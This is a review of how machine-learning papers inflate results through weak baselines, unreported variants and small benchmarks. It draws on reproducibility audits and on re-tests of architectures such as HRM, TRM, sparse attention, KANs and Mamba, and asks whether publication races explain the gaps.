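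Weak baselines also inflate results when AI agents do the research. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which tests agents that speed up the software for running language models, includes a program that ran 10.6 times faster than the naive version the agent started from, but only 2.03 times faster than the fair baseline the agent had actually improved on. A well-known speed-up from the company Sakana fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times under a fairer comparison, with no change to the code.

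### Whether the published numbers come back

Repeating a paper's experiments exactly shows whether the paper described its method well enough and whether its numbers were real. It can't reveal a weak baseline, because the baseline will be just as weak the second time.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods from 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He mostly counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, and he succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%). He asked for help with 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Raff says this may be partly because a reply encouraged him to keep trying. The difference is also consistent with the idea that the original team can fix a paper's gaps far more easily than anyone else,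 often with a single email.

Raff did this work by hand over several years, but AI agents can now attempt hundreds of papers in weeks. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited all 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the results with the paper. It completed 105 re-runs, confirming more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. 程 gives the same 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five claims that could be checked. By either count, the system confirmed more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one in ten papers.

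A failed re-run doesn't mean that the research was wrong or dishonest. Common causes were missing files and software that no longer worked, and four papers depended on models that their owners had since taken offline. Some papers were harder to excuse. One promoted its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the model's internal numbers), but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as much. Another included a table of results from an AI judge that did not appear in the released code.

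Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the website AlphaXiv organised a bigger effort, an open challenge in which volunteers used coding agents to test ICML 2026 papers. The goal, according to the agents' instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, was to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers over 19 days. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and everything they tested in 266 (12%). In 23%, at least one claim was contradicted or in dispute. Separate teams also got conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed re-run can reflect the person or agent running it as well as the paper.

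In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much reproducing a paper's results depends on what its authors release. They picked one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, using the least resource-intensive experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. Four AI agents tried to reproduce each result.

| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Results reproduced by the best agent |
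|---|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

The shares come from 687 papers that an AI classifier sorted. The remaining 10% had no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not get.

Agents did worst when there was no code, as expected. But they also failed on most papers whose authors had released everything, often because of the agents' own mistakes. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents usually stopped early. Three of the four agents ran on models with downloadable weights, and stronger models would probably do better. The 41% is therefore a lower limit on how many of these results are reproducible, and is weak evidence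 of how careful the authors were.

These projects make it much easier to find a paper that doesn't hold up, but re-running one in full is still expensive. The median cost in SAI's audit was $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. Few researchers will spend that much on somebody else's paper. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for reproducibility studies that is now an official track at NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers this year.

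### Missing checks that cost almost nothing

A team in a hurry saves the most time by skipping the slow checks, such as extra training runs or careful tuning of the baseline. If racing were the main reason for thin evaluation, authors should usually include the checks that take a few minutes. They often don't:

| Missing from the paper | What it would take to add | How often it was missing | Source |
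|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the scores, when the authors had already repeated the experiment | Print one more number | 51 of 83 papers | Destefanis and colleagues |
| A score that shows whether the method beats guessing | Calculate it from the same predictions | 39 of 97 papers | Destefanis and colleagues |
| Correction for running many statistical tests | A standard adjustment | 18 of 46 papers | Destefanis and colleagues |
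| Speed compared with the standard program, when the neural network is slower | Time both programs | 53 of 60 papers | McGreivy and Hakim |

A matched baseline for solving fluid equations can take just as little computing time, since the coarse grid that many authors failed to try runs faster than the fine grid they used. So a shortage of time or machines doesn't explain much of what these two audits found. Haste can't be ruled out, since people under pressure also forget easy things, but ignorance, habit and a wish for good results are more likely explanations for these omissions.

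The last row of the table comes from a comparison that McGreivy and Hakim designed to separate the wish for good results from other causes. They compared the 76 papers whose authors claimed to beat a standard program with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular kind of method known to be much slower than standard programs at this job. Both groups were solving the same kind of equation and had the same reason to report speed. In the first group, 80% gave a speed comparison in the abstract. In the second, 8% did, and only 12% mentioned speed comparisons anywhere in the paper. Authors seem to leave out a comparison when they expect to lose it. This assumes that the second group expected to lose, which McGreivy and Hakim inferred from the method's known weakness without asking them.

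Even an author with no competitors would be tempted to report overoptimistic results. McGreivy and Hakim attribute such overoptimism to the many choices researchers can make after seeing their results, combined with rewards for positive findings. Papers with positive results are easier to publish and get more citations. In scientific applications of machine learning, jobs and funding also depend on the belief that the technology will be useful. McGreivy and Hakim add that most of these researchers mean well, but are looking for ways machine learning helps and so are less interested in the ways it doesn't.

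They blame other weak baselines on a lack of expertise. Many machine-learning researchers don't know which standard program is best for a given equation, and specialists in those programs publish few benchmarks that would tell them. Even experts can find it hard to predict which program will be fastest. Extra months wouldn't solve this unless the team used them to consult a specialist.

Researchers may also believe that an incomplete evaluation is thorough. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI community tends to equate rigor with correct mathematics, large benchmarks and a long list of competing methods. An author who tests on twelve benchmarks against fifteen competing methods has met that standard, even if no one has shown that the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The paper contains no data, but its argument, if correct, would explain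 why a paper can have a very large results table and no failure analysis. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues also mention cost and strict timelines among the pressures that decide which work gets done.

### Deadlines, page limits and computing power

Research on defect prediction offers a rough test of whether conference deadlines make experiments less thorough. Journals have no fixed deadlines, allow more pages, and usually put a paper through several rounds of review. If conference deadlines were the main cause of weak experiments, journal papers should have better ones. Destefanis and colleagues found that the typical journal paper had four problems, compared with five for the typical conference paper. But the difference disappeared when they counted only problems with the experiments, not the reporting. Raff also found no significant difference in reproducibility between journals, conferences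 and workshops.

The comparison between journal and conference papers is imperfect, because different kinds of researchers may choose journals, and many conference papers later become journal papers. It is still weak evidence against racing as an explanation for poorly designed experiments, at least in defect prediction. Researchers who publish in journals are presumably less worried about rivals, but their experiments were no better designed.

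Page limits seem to affect how well authors explain their work. In Raff's study, the papers that took six or more readings to understand were between three and six pages shorter than the others, and readability predicted successful reproduction better than any other feature of a paper he measured. Papers with an appendix weren't any more reproducible, however. In defect prediction, longer papers also tended to include more of the information needed to repeat the experiment. A lack of space can explain why a paper doesn't describe its tuning procedure, but not why its baseline was never tuned.

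Where each run is expensive, scarce computing power explains thin evaluation better than priority races do. Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one. Lipton and Steinhardt gave an example in which skipping ablations was probably right. The paper that made neural networks dominant at recognising objects in photographs introduced several techniques at once without testing them separately, and later work showed that some were unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive at the time, and the result so important, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it for the field. Most papers aren't like that one, and Lipton and Steinhardt thought that better standards would often take only a few extra days of experiments.

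Tuning takes a lot of computing power, but even a team with little of it can divide it equally between its own method and the baseline. Authors naturally spend more effort on their own method, and many have no procedure to prevent this. In evolutionary computation, only 25 of the 168 papers that Da Ros and colleagues examined used an automated method to choose settings. When people choose settings by hand, it is very hard to tell how much effort each method received.

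### Paper counts, reviewers and success

Pressure to publish many papers probably matters a great deal in defect prediction. The typical paper in the audit received 1.2 citations a year, and 25 of the 101 had never been cited. Being first in such a field earns little credit, so a priority race is an unlikely reason for carelessness. Two papers in the audit also contained phrases like "novel insects" in place of "new bugs". Such phrases usually come from running copied text through translation software to hide plagiarism, and they are a common sign of paper mills, which produce fake papers rather than compete to make discoveries first.

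Lipton and Steinhardt suspected in 2018 that complacency was one reason authors with strong results sometimes skipped the experiments that would explain them. Reviewers had little reason to stop this. If they rejected a flawed paper with strong results, the authors could submit it to the next conference without fixing it, and reviewers there might not notice the flaw. Experienced reviewers were also scarce. Newcomers are more likely to demand a novel architecture and to overlook a missing ablation, while experienced reviewers have too many papers to read each one closely.

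Journalists and investors added to the problem. Lipton had seen investors drawn to start-ups whose research had been in the news, and some start-ups raised money on the strength of a single paper. This is close to a priority race, because attention goes to whoever announces something first, but a striking claim also attracts attention when nobody is competing to publish it.

Lipton and Steinhardt called all of this speculation. They had no measurements showing that the problems were increasing, and similar complaints are old. In 1988, Cohen and Howe objected that AI researchers rarely published any evaluation of their systems' performance, so even a modern paper with one seed and an untuned baseline evaluates more than most papers did then.

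### Whether contested topics fare worse

Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and found no statistically significant relationship between a paper's year and whether he succeeded (p = 0.964, against a usual threshold of 0.05). Competition has grown greatly over the decades, so if it were the main cause of poor work, the older papers should have been more reliable. The result is evidence against a long decline, but most of the papers came from 2000 or later, Raff chose them according to his own interests, and all of them predate the recent surge in preprints. He also tested whether methods worked as described, and a method can do so even if its advantage over a baseline comes from tuning.

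None of these audits compared papers on contested topics with papers on quiet ones, so they cannot link thin evaluation to racing. Chen and colleagues found that few studies of self-improving AI, a busy topic, repeated the whole process, but they had no quieter topic for comparison. They found the same weakness in 20 established works on self-improvement from outside their search.

Evaluations are also thin in fields that publish few papers. The evolutionary-computation track that Da Ros and colleagues studied publishes only 12 to 21 full papers a year, and most of them still leave out basic information. Authors can do incomplete work even when they have few rivals, though more rivals could make the problem worse.

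McGreivy and Hakim's list of 76 papers allows a crude check of Hill and Stein's prediction that the most important work suffers most. Only one of the ten most cited papers had a fair baseline, which fits the prediction. But eight of the 38 most cited papers had fair baselines, compared with six of the 38 least cited, so over the whole list the more cited papers did slightly better. Citations are also a poor measure of importance here, because a weak baseline makes it easy to claim a thousandfold speed-up, and such a claim attracts citations. Hill and Stein avoided this problem by estimating importance in advance.

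Ritzert's collection would allow a better test. It already records which baseline scores were lower than one already in print when the paper was published. A researcher could add the date of each paper's first preprint and count how many other teams posted results on the same dataset within a few months of it. If racing leads authors to neglect their baselines, understated baseline scores should be more common when many teams were working on a dataset at once. The researcher would have to adjust for a dataset's popularity, because a baseline is more likely to fall below a published score when there are more of them. The test would also miss authors who hurried to beat a rival who never appeared, a problem that also hid the effect of individual races in structural biology.

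## Cases of new architectures re-tested by others

Researchers auditing hundreds of papers can't follow any one claim for long. Individual cases show what a first paper left out, how soon somebody supplied it, and whether the method held up, but they rarely show whether the authors were racing anyone.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, an AI lab in Singapore, announced a very small network that beat much larger language models at puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took their inspiration from the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. Their model, HRM, solves a puzzle like this:

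1. A fast module works on the puzzle for several steps while the state of a slow module stays fixed.
2. The slow module takes in the result and updates once, which gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After a few such cycles the model produces a draft answer. A learned signal then either ends the process or starts another pass from the current state.

Researchers call the repeated passes in step 3 the refinement loop.

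HRM's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. HRM, with only 27 million parameters, scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. It also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus, while the language models solved none.

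Wang, Li and colleagues also trained a transformer, the standard design behind language models, on the same data, and it scored 21.0%. This baseline had neither the two modules nor the refinement loop, so readers couldn't tell which of them had nearly doubled the score. The invented attention layer and its new training schedule had the same problem.

The missing ablation appeared in August 2025, in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize runs the benchmark. Its researchers put an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters into HRM's training set-up and left everything else alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives the figures from that analysis:

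| Network | Single pass | With the refinement loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about level with HRM | 35.7% |
| HRM's fast and slow modules | 19% | 39.0% |

The loop adds about 20 points to the score, and the two-module design that gave the paper its title adds about three. Some of those three points may come from HRM doing more computation than a transformer of the same size, and from nobody having tuned the transformer.

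HRM's training data included the worked examples, though not the answers, from the test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. When answering, HRM receives a label for each puzzle instead of the worked examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data.

These scores are all for puzzles that anyone can download. On 100 hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32%. Chance could explain part of the drop, and ARC Prize concluded that HRM hadn't simply overfitted to the public set. But ARC Prize also tests commercial models on the hidden puzzles, so 32% is the fairer number to compare with o3-mini-high's 34.5%, and it gives HRM no lead. The score is still impressive for such a small network.

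There is no direct evidence that Sapient was in a race, and there is some reason to doubt that haste explains the missing transformer test. A full run of training and testing cost ARC Prize $148.50 and took just over nine hours, so swapping in a transformer would have taken little money or time. Wang, Li and colleagues also compared HRM's internal activity with measurements from the mouse brain, and repeated the analysis on an untrained network as a control. A team short of time would probably have dropped that comparison before the transformer test. It seems more likely that they were convinced the brain-like design was responsible for HRM's results and didn't think to test a transformer.

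### The smaller model that followed

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, complained of HRM's "lack of ablation table" and set out to learn which parts mattered. This work led to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in October 2025. TRM keeps a current answer and a kind of scratchpad. A single two-layer network revises the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 5.0%.

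This time the paper came with ablations, on the hard Sudokus:

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| Without averaging the model's parameters over training | 79.9% |
| Four layers instead of two | 79.5% |
| With HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

Training normally traces an error back through every step of a network's calculation. HRM's shortcut traces it through only the last step of each module, which saves a lot of memory. Wang, Li and colleagues justified the shortcut with a theorem that applies once a network has settled into a steady state. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM takes only four steps before it applies the shortcut, and that a figure in the HRM paper shows it hasn't settled by then. TRM with the shortcut does about as well as HRM, so the shortcut may account for most of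 the gap between the two models on Sudoku.

These ablations cover one kind of puzzle. The version of TRM that does best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test and scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, so a part that helps on one benchmark may be useless or harmful on another.

TRM soon had a re-test of its own. In December 2025 Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public copy of the model that ARC Prize had used to verify its score. They ran three main checks:

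- The standard procedure has the model solve 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and take the most common answer. This scored 40.0%, compared with 29.25% for a single attempt.
- When they replaced a puzzle's label with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero.
- The model reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its fourth, so most of the repeated reasoning added little.

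The refinement loop may still be valuable despite the last result, because it may help TRM mainly during training. ARC Prize had found this to be true of HRM, which does much better when trained with many passes, even if it answers in one. Roye-Azar and colleagues also tested a copy of TRM with shallower recursion than TRM's strongest version, and they limited their conclusions to that copy.

It took about six months to work out roughly why these models do well. That was quick, and it depended on public code and cheap training. The original idea also turned out to be worth pursuing. TRM won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (ICML 2026) presents a new training method that keeps TRM's performance strong with far fewer reasoning steps.

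### Two papers in the same week

There is some evidence of a race between two Chinese companies that published similar ideas within days of each other in February 2025. Both wanted to reduce the computation that attention requires. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

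DeepSeek's sparse attention method, NSA, gives each token short summaries of the whole text, the full content of the 16 blocks that seem most relevant, and the most recent 512 tokens (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Native Sparse Attention*). For a text of 65,536 tokens, this comes to about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 tokens from the chosen blocks and the 512 recent tokens. The total of 5,632 is less than a tenth of what ordinary attention uses.

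Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, posted its version, *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), on 18 February. *MoBA* cuts the text into blocks, and each token attends only to its own block and the few others whose average content matches it best. With blocks of 512 tokens and three blocks per token, a token at the end of a 32,768-token text attends to under 5% of it.

The two teams tested quite different things:

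| | NSA (DeepSeek) | MoBA (Moonshot) |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 27 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, converted to MoBA |
| Comparison with full attention | Yes, with the same training | Yes, with similar training |
| Comparison with other sparse methods | Four methods, on long documents | None |
| Behaviour at different model sizes | Not tested systematically | Five sizes, from 0.6 to 2.1 billion parameters |
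| Ablations | Other ways of choosing blocks, but not the removal of each view | Block size, and how many layers keep full attention |
| Attention while writing an answer | Sparse | Full |
| Longest text in a search for a hidden fact | 64,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Both teams compared their method with full attention, the most important baseline and an expensive one, because it requires training a second large model. Neither evaluation appears to have been rushed through in a few days. DeepSeek reported that NSA beat full attention on seven of nine general benchmarks. Moonshot reported that MoBA roughly matched full attention, doing better on seven of 16 benchmarks and worse on nine.

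NSA has three views, but the paper includes no experiment that removes them one at a time, so it isn't clear that the method needs all three. Its claimed 11.6-fold speed-up in generating text was calculated from how much memory the method reads, not timed. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, its advantage at the longer answer limit was 5.4 percentage points, or fewer than two questions. The rival sparse methods that DeepSeek tested were add-ons for a finished model, which put them at a disadvantage against a method that was part of training from the start.

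The largest gap in the MoBA paper is that it doesn't compare MoBA with any rival sparse method. The benchmark scores also partly reflect full attention, since the model used MoBA only to read the question and kept full attention in its last three layers, as Lu and colleagues disclosed. They also reported that MoBA was slightly worse at predicting the end of long texts and sometimes did poorly in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

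In November 2025, outside researchers Xiao, Guo and colleagues wrote in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* that the principles behind MoBA's performance were "poorly understood" and that it lacked efficient code for GPUs. They found that smaller blocks make it easier to pick the relevant parts of the text, which fits Moonshot's own ablation, and wrote code to make small blocks fast. Their improved version matched full attention in models they trained from scratch. By then, the original paper by Lu and colleagues had been accepted to the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

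By Hill and Stein's definition, this was almost certainly a race. MoBA was already running in Kimi when Moonshot posted the paper, so the company must have finished most of the work before NSA became public. But the dates don't show that either company knew about the other, or that one rushed its paper out in response. Even if Moonshot posted its report early because of NSA, the report could already have been finished, with no experiments dropped.

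The two papers are weak evidence about the effects of racing, because if it made both teams cut corners, both papers would be equally affected and comparing them would not reveal it. A proper test needs similar papers from teams with no rival. The two evaluations probably differ because the companies needed to know different things. Moonshot wanted to make an existing model cheaper, so it tested conversion and very long texts, while DeepSeek tested what happens when a model trains with sparse attention from the beginning.

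### Two older cases

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) show how much the baseline can affect how good a new architecture looks. An ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron) multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A KAN learns the curves themselves, one for each connection. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced KANs in spring 2024 and tested them mostly on fitting formulas and on small scientific problems, where they beat ordinary networks of similar or larger size. They didn't run an equal-budget comparison on the usual machine-learning tasks, such as recognising images.

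*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) re-tested Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) about three months after the paper that introduced them. It compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computing. KANs did better only at representing formulas, and ordinary networks were generally better at image, language and audio tasks. An ordinary network given the type of flexible curve that KANs use matched or beat them on formulas too. KANs also forgot old tasks faster than ordinary networks in a standard test, although the original paper had presented resistance to forgetting as a strength.

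Comparisons published in 2026 still disagreed. KANs were more accurate on nine of 12 datasets in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), while ordinary networks were slightly but consistently better in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), though the ordinary networks were much larger. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) offers a good explanation for such disagreements. On a physics problem, a KAN clearly beat an ordinary network with default settings, but tuning the ordinary network shrank the gap at least ninefold. Which network did better then depended on whether the researchers measured training in rounds or in seconds. The July 2024 re-test was therefore right that comparisons need a matched baseline, but there is more than one reasonable way to match it.

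There is no direct evidence of a race behind the first KAN paper, and Hill and Stein's model predicts less racing over an idea this unusual.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao posted Mamba in December 2023 as an alternative to attention. A Mamba model keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text, learning what to add and what to forget, whereas attention looks back at every earlier token. Mamba's computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. ICLR rejected the paper in early 2024. Reviewers objected, among other things, to missing results on Long Range Arena, a standard set of tests for models that handle long sequences, and to the paper's reliance on how well the models predicted text.

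Mamba did not turn out to be a weak method, despite the missing tests. Researchers built on it widely. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hybrid designs, which mix attention with layers of this general type, are now mainstream for language models. In Qwen3.5, one of the paper's two reference models, three of every four layers use a related technique called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses full attention.

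The reviewers may also have been right. More than a year after Mamba appeared, Lu and colleagues still described the evidence that such models handle complex reasoning as limited, and the later designs keep some full attention. Two competing designs, RetNet and RWKV, appeared in the same year as Mamba, so a race is plausible, but nobody has shown that it influenced which tests Gu and Dao ran.

### A case from 2026

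In a standard network, residual connections add each layer's output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. In early 2026, Moonshot's Kimi Team proposed replacing them with Attention Residuals, which give each layer a weighted sum of the earlier outputs. The weights depend on how useful each output is to that layer. If layer 20 mostly needs layer 3's output, it can give that output a large weight, whereas a plain sum counts all the earlier outputs equally.

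The extra flexibility takes memory because the network has to keep the earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a version that uses less memory by grouping layers into blocks and keeping one sum per block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model whose developers chose this version. They noted that a naive implementation of the full method would triple the memory for stored results during training, and they added a learned scaling step because it improved performance in their experiments. It is a good sign that another developer adopted the method, but this is not a controlled comparison.

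In May 2026, Luo, Cai and Hu re-tested Attention Residuals in *Delta Attention Residuals*, using models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters. They argued that Attention Residuals uses the running totals after each layer, which are very similar to one another, and that a layer should instead choose among the changes each earlier layer made. Their variant predicted text better than both ordinary residual connections and Attention Residuals at every size, by 1.7% to 8.2% on the usual measure.

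However, Luo and colleagues may not have tested the original method. According to both *Depth Memory* and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Attention Residuals already combines the outputs of earlier layers, meaning what each layer adds to the running total, rather than the totals themselves. This is very close to the change that Luo and colleagues recommend. If those descriptions are right, their baseline was weaker than the Kimi Team's design, and part of their improvement comes from fixing a mistake in the baseline. They also had their own method to promote. A re-test can therefore have the same faults as a first paper, and this comparison doesn't settle how good Attention Residuals is.

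In *mHC* (December 2025), DeepSeek, another company working on the same part of the network, proposed splitting the running total into several parallel streams and limiting how they mix. Its researchers reported stable training at large scale with almost no extra computing, based on evidence from a 27-billion-parameter model. The language model Motif 3 uses the method but with different scaling, because repeated amplification could produce extreme values in very deep networks (*Motif 3*, 2026). Researchers have only recently begun to examine what the separate streams do after training, according to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026).

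There is no public evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot cut its tests of replacements for residual connections because of the other company. The two may have been racing, as they apparently were over sparse attention a year earlier, but their methods are different and their papers appeared further apart than the ones on sparse attention.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

ARC Prize examined HRM closely because it was novel and popular, with discussions of the paper on X drawing over 4 million views. Most new architectures never get that kind of attention, so nobody finds out whether their evaluations have the same gaps.

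The biggest claims also tend to get the most attention, and they are more likely to be partly due to luck. Suppose 100 teams each publish an architecture with a true gain of one point, and chance shifts each reported gain by a typical error of one point. The five largest reported gains will average about three points. If those five become famous and others re-test them, the average gain will fall to about one point, even though all 100 teams were equally careful. A list of famous disappointments would therefore look much the same whether or not the teams had rushed.

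Cost also affects which claims get re-tested. ARC Prize considers a system for verification only if its code is open and a test costs less than $10,000 and finishes within 12 hours. HRM easily met the cost limit, but most outsiders cannot check a 27-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Claims about small models with public code are therefore over-represented among those that others have overturned.

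Wang, Zhu and colleagues surveyed work on new architectures and found that academic papers made up about a third of it but received less than 10% of the citations. They add that companies rarely reveal which ideas they tried and abandoned.

Mamba is a biased example in the other direction, because people remember it for succeeding after a rejection and forget the papers that a conference rejected for missing tests and nobody used afterwards. It shows that a good method can have an incomplete first evaluation, but not that this happens often. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 modifications under equal conditions in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Only two passed the statistical test in the smaller model, and one of those was unstable in the larger.

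A fairer sample for re-testing would be drawn at random from all the architecture papers posted in a given month, before anyone knew which ones would become famous.

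## How the choice of benchmarks shapes results

Famous architectures are a biased sample, because surprising results attract attention and are often partly lucky. The same bias can arise within a single paper, because authors run more experiments than they report and tend to report the ones that went well.

Evaluation choices can inflate a method's results in three main ways. Authors can test the method on benchmarks that happen to suit it, report the best of several versions, or test a model on questions that were already in its training data. All three can happen without dishonesty or a rival. Some also save time, which would make them attractive to a team racing to publish first.

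### The best of five equal variants

Suppose a team builds five variants of a new layer, all with a true score of 71.0. The measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The variants might score 70.4, 70.8, 71.0, 71.2 and 71.6, and the team reports 71.6. On average, the best of five scores is 1.16 standard deviations above the true score, or 0.58 points here.

If the baseline is exactly as good as the five variants and the team runs each method once, all six runs are equally likely to score highest, so the best variant has a five-in-six chance of beating the baseline.

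| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score (points) | Chance of beating an equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 95% |
| 50 | 1.12 | 98% |

These figures assume that luck affects each variant separately. Variants of one model usually get many of the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and the team gains less by choosing among them. If the correlation between the scores is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation for five versions of a small language model. It was 0.46 when they accounted for chance in the selection of benchmark questions, and 0.92 when they accounted for chance in the selection of subjects in one benchmark. Those correlations would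 cut the 0.58-point excess to about 0.43 and 0.16 points.

A team that has built five variants already has their scores, so reporting the best one takes no extra time. To avoid the bias this introduces, the team can run the winner once more, with a new seed and on questions it hasn't used yet, and report that score instead. If a run takes two days, this adds two days. A team in a race may not want to spend the time, but an author with no rival also has a reason to skip the extra run, since the second score will usually be lower.

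### Typical claimed gains are about as small

In medical imaging, the typical claimed gain is one percentage point, so a 0.58-point difference due to luck would account for more than half of it. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on methods that classify medical images or outline structures in them. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the outlining papers supported this with a significance test.

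The test sets were also small, with a median of 500 images for classification. At that size, chance moves the score of a method that is 85% accurate by about 1.6 points. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's winning method was really no better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. They had to guess how much the methods' mistakes overlap, because papers rarely report this, but other plausible guesses gave similar results. Showing a one-point gain convincingly would take a test set at least eight times larger.

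Luck can also pick the winner when no team hides anything. On a public leaderboard with many entries, the one on top has probably been lucky, even if every team submitted only once. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how lucky for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which 173 systems had scores. They did it like this:

1. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the systems again on those tasks.
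2. They took the new winner and checked how much higher it scored on the drawn tasks than on the full 500.
3. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down by about a quarter, because luck matters less with 500 tasks than with 268.

On one benchmark, luck raised the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% by an estimated 0.9 points, so their true score was probably nearer 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, because the previous record holder had probably been lucky too, which partly cancels out the new leader's luck. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess from luck ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

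Yang and Chen found even less support for small gaps on another leaderboard. They compared each model with the one ranked just below it, and in 391 of 394 pairs the gap was small enough to be due to chance, even before allowing for any private selection among variants.

Many newer benchmarks use one language model to grade another's answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined a sample of papers that compare systems this way. Only about 46% of the papers it could check reported any uncertainty, and it concluded that the field reports differences much smaller than its evaluation methods can detect.

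### Private tests in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million head-to-head comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena. It found that a few companies had tested many versions of their models anonymously, then published only the score of the one they chose. In the first three months of 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The NeurIPS version of the paper reports that Meta made one of its 27 versions public, and that it took second place. The paper discloses that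 several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

To see how much private testing could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

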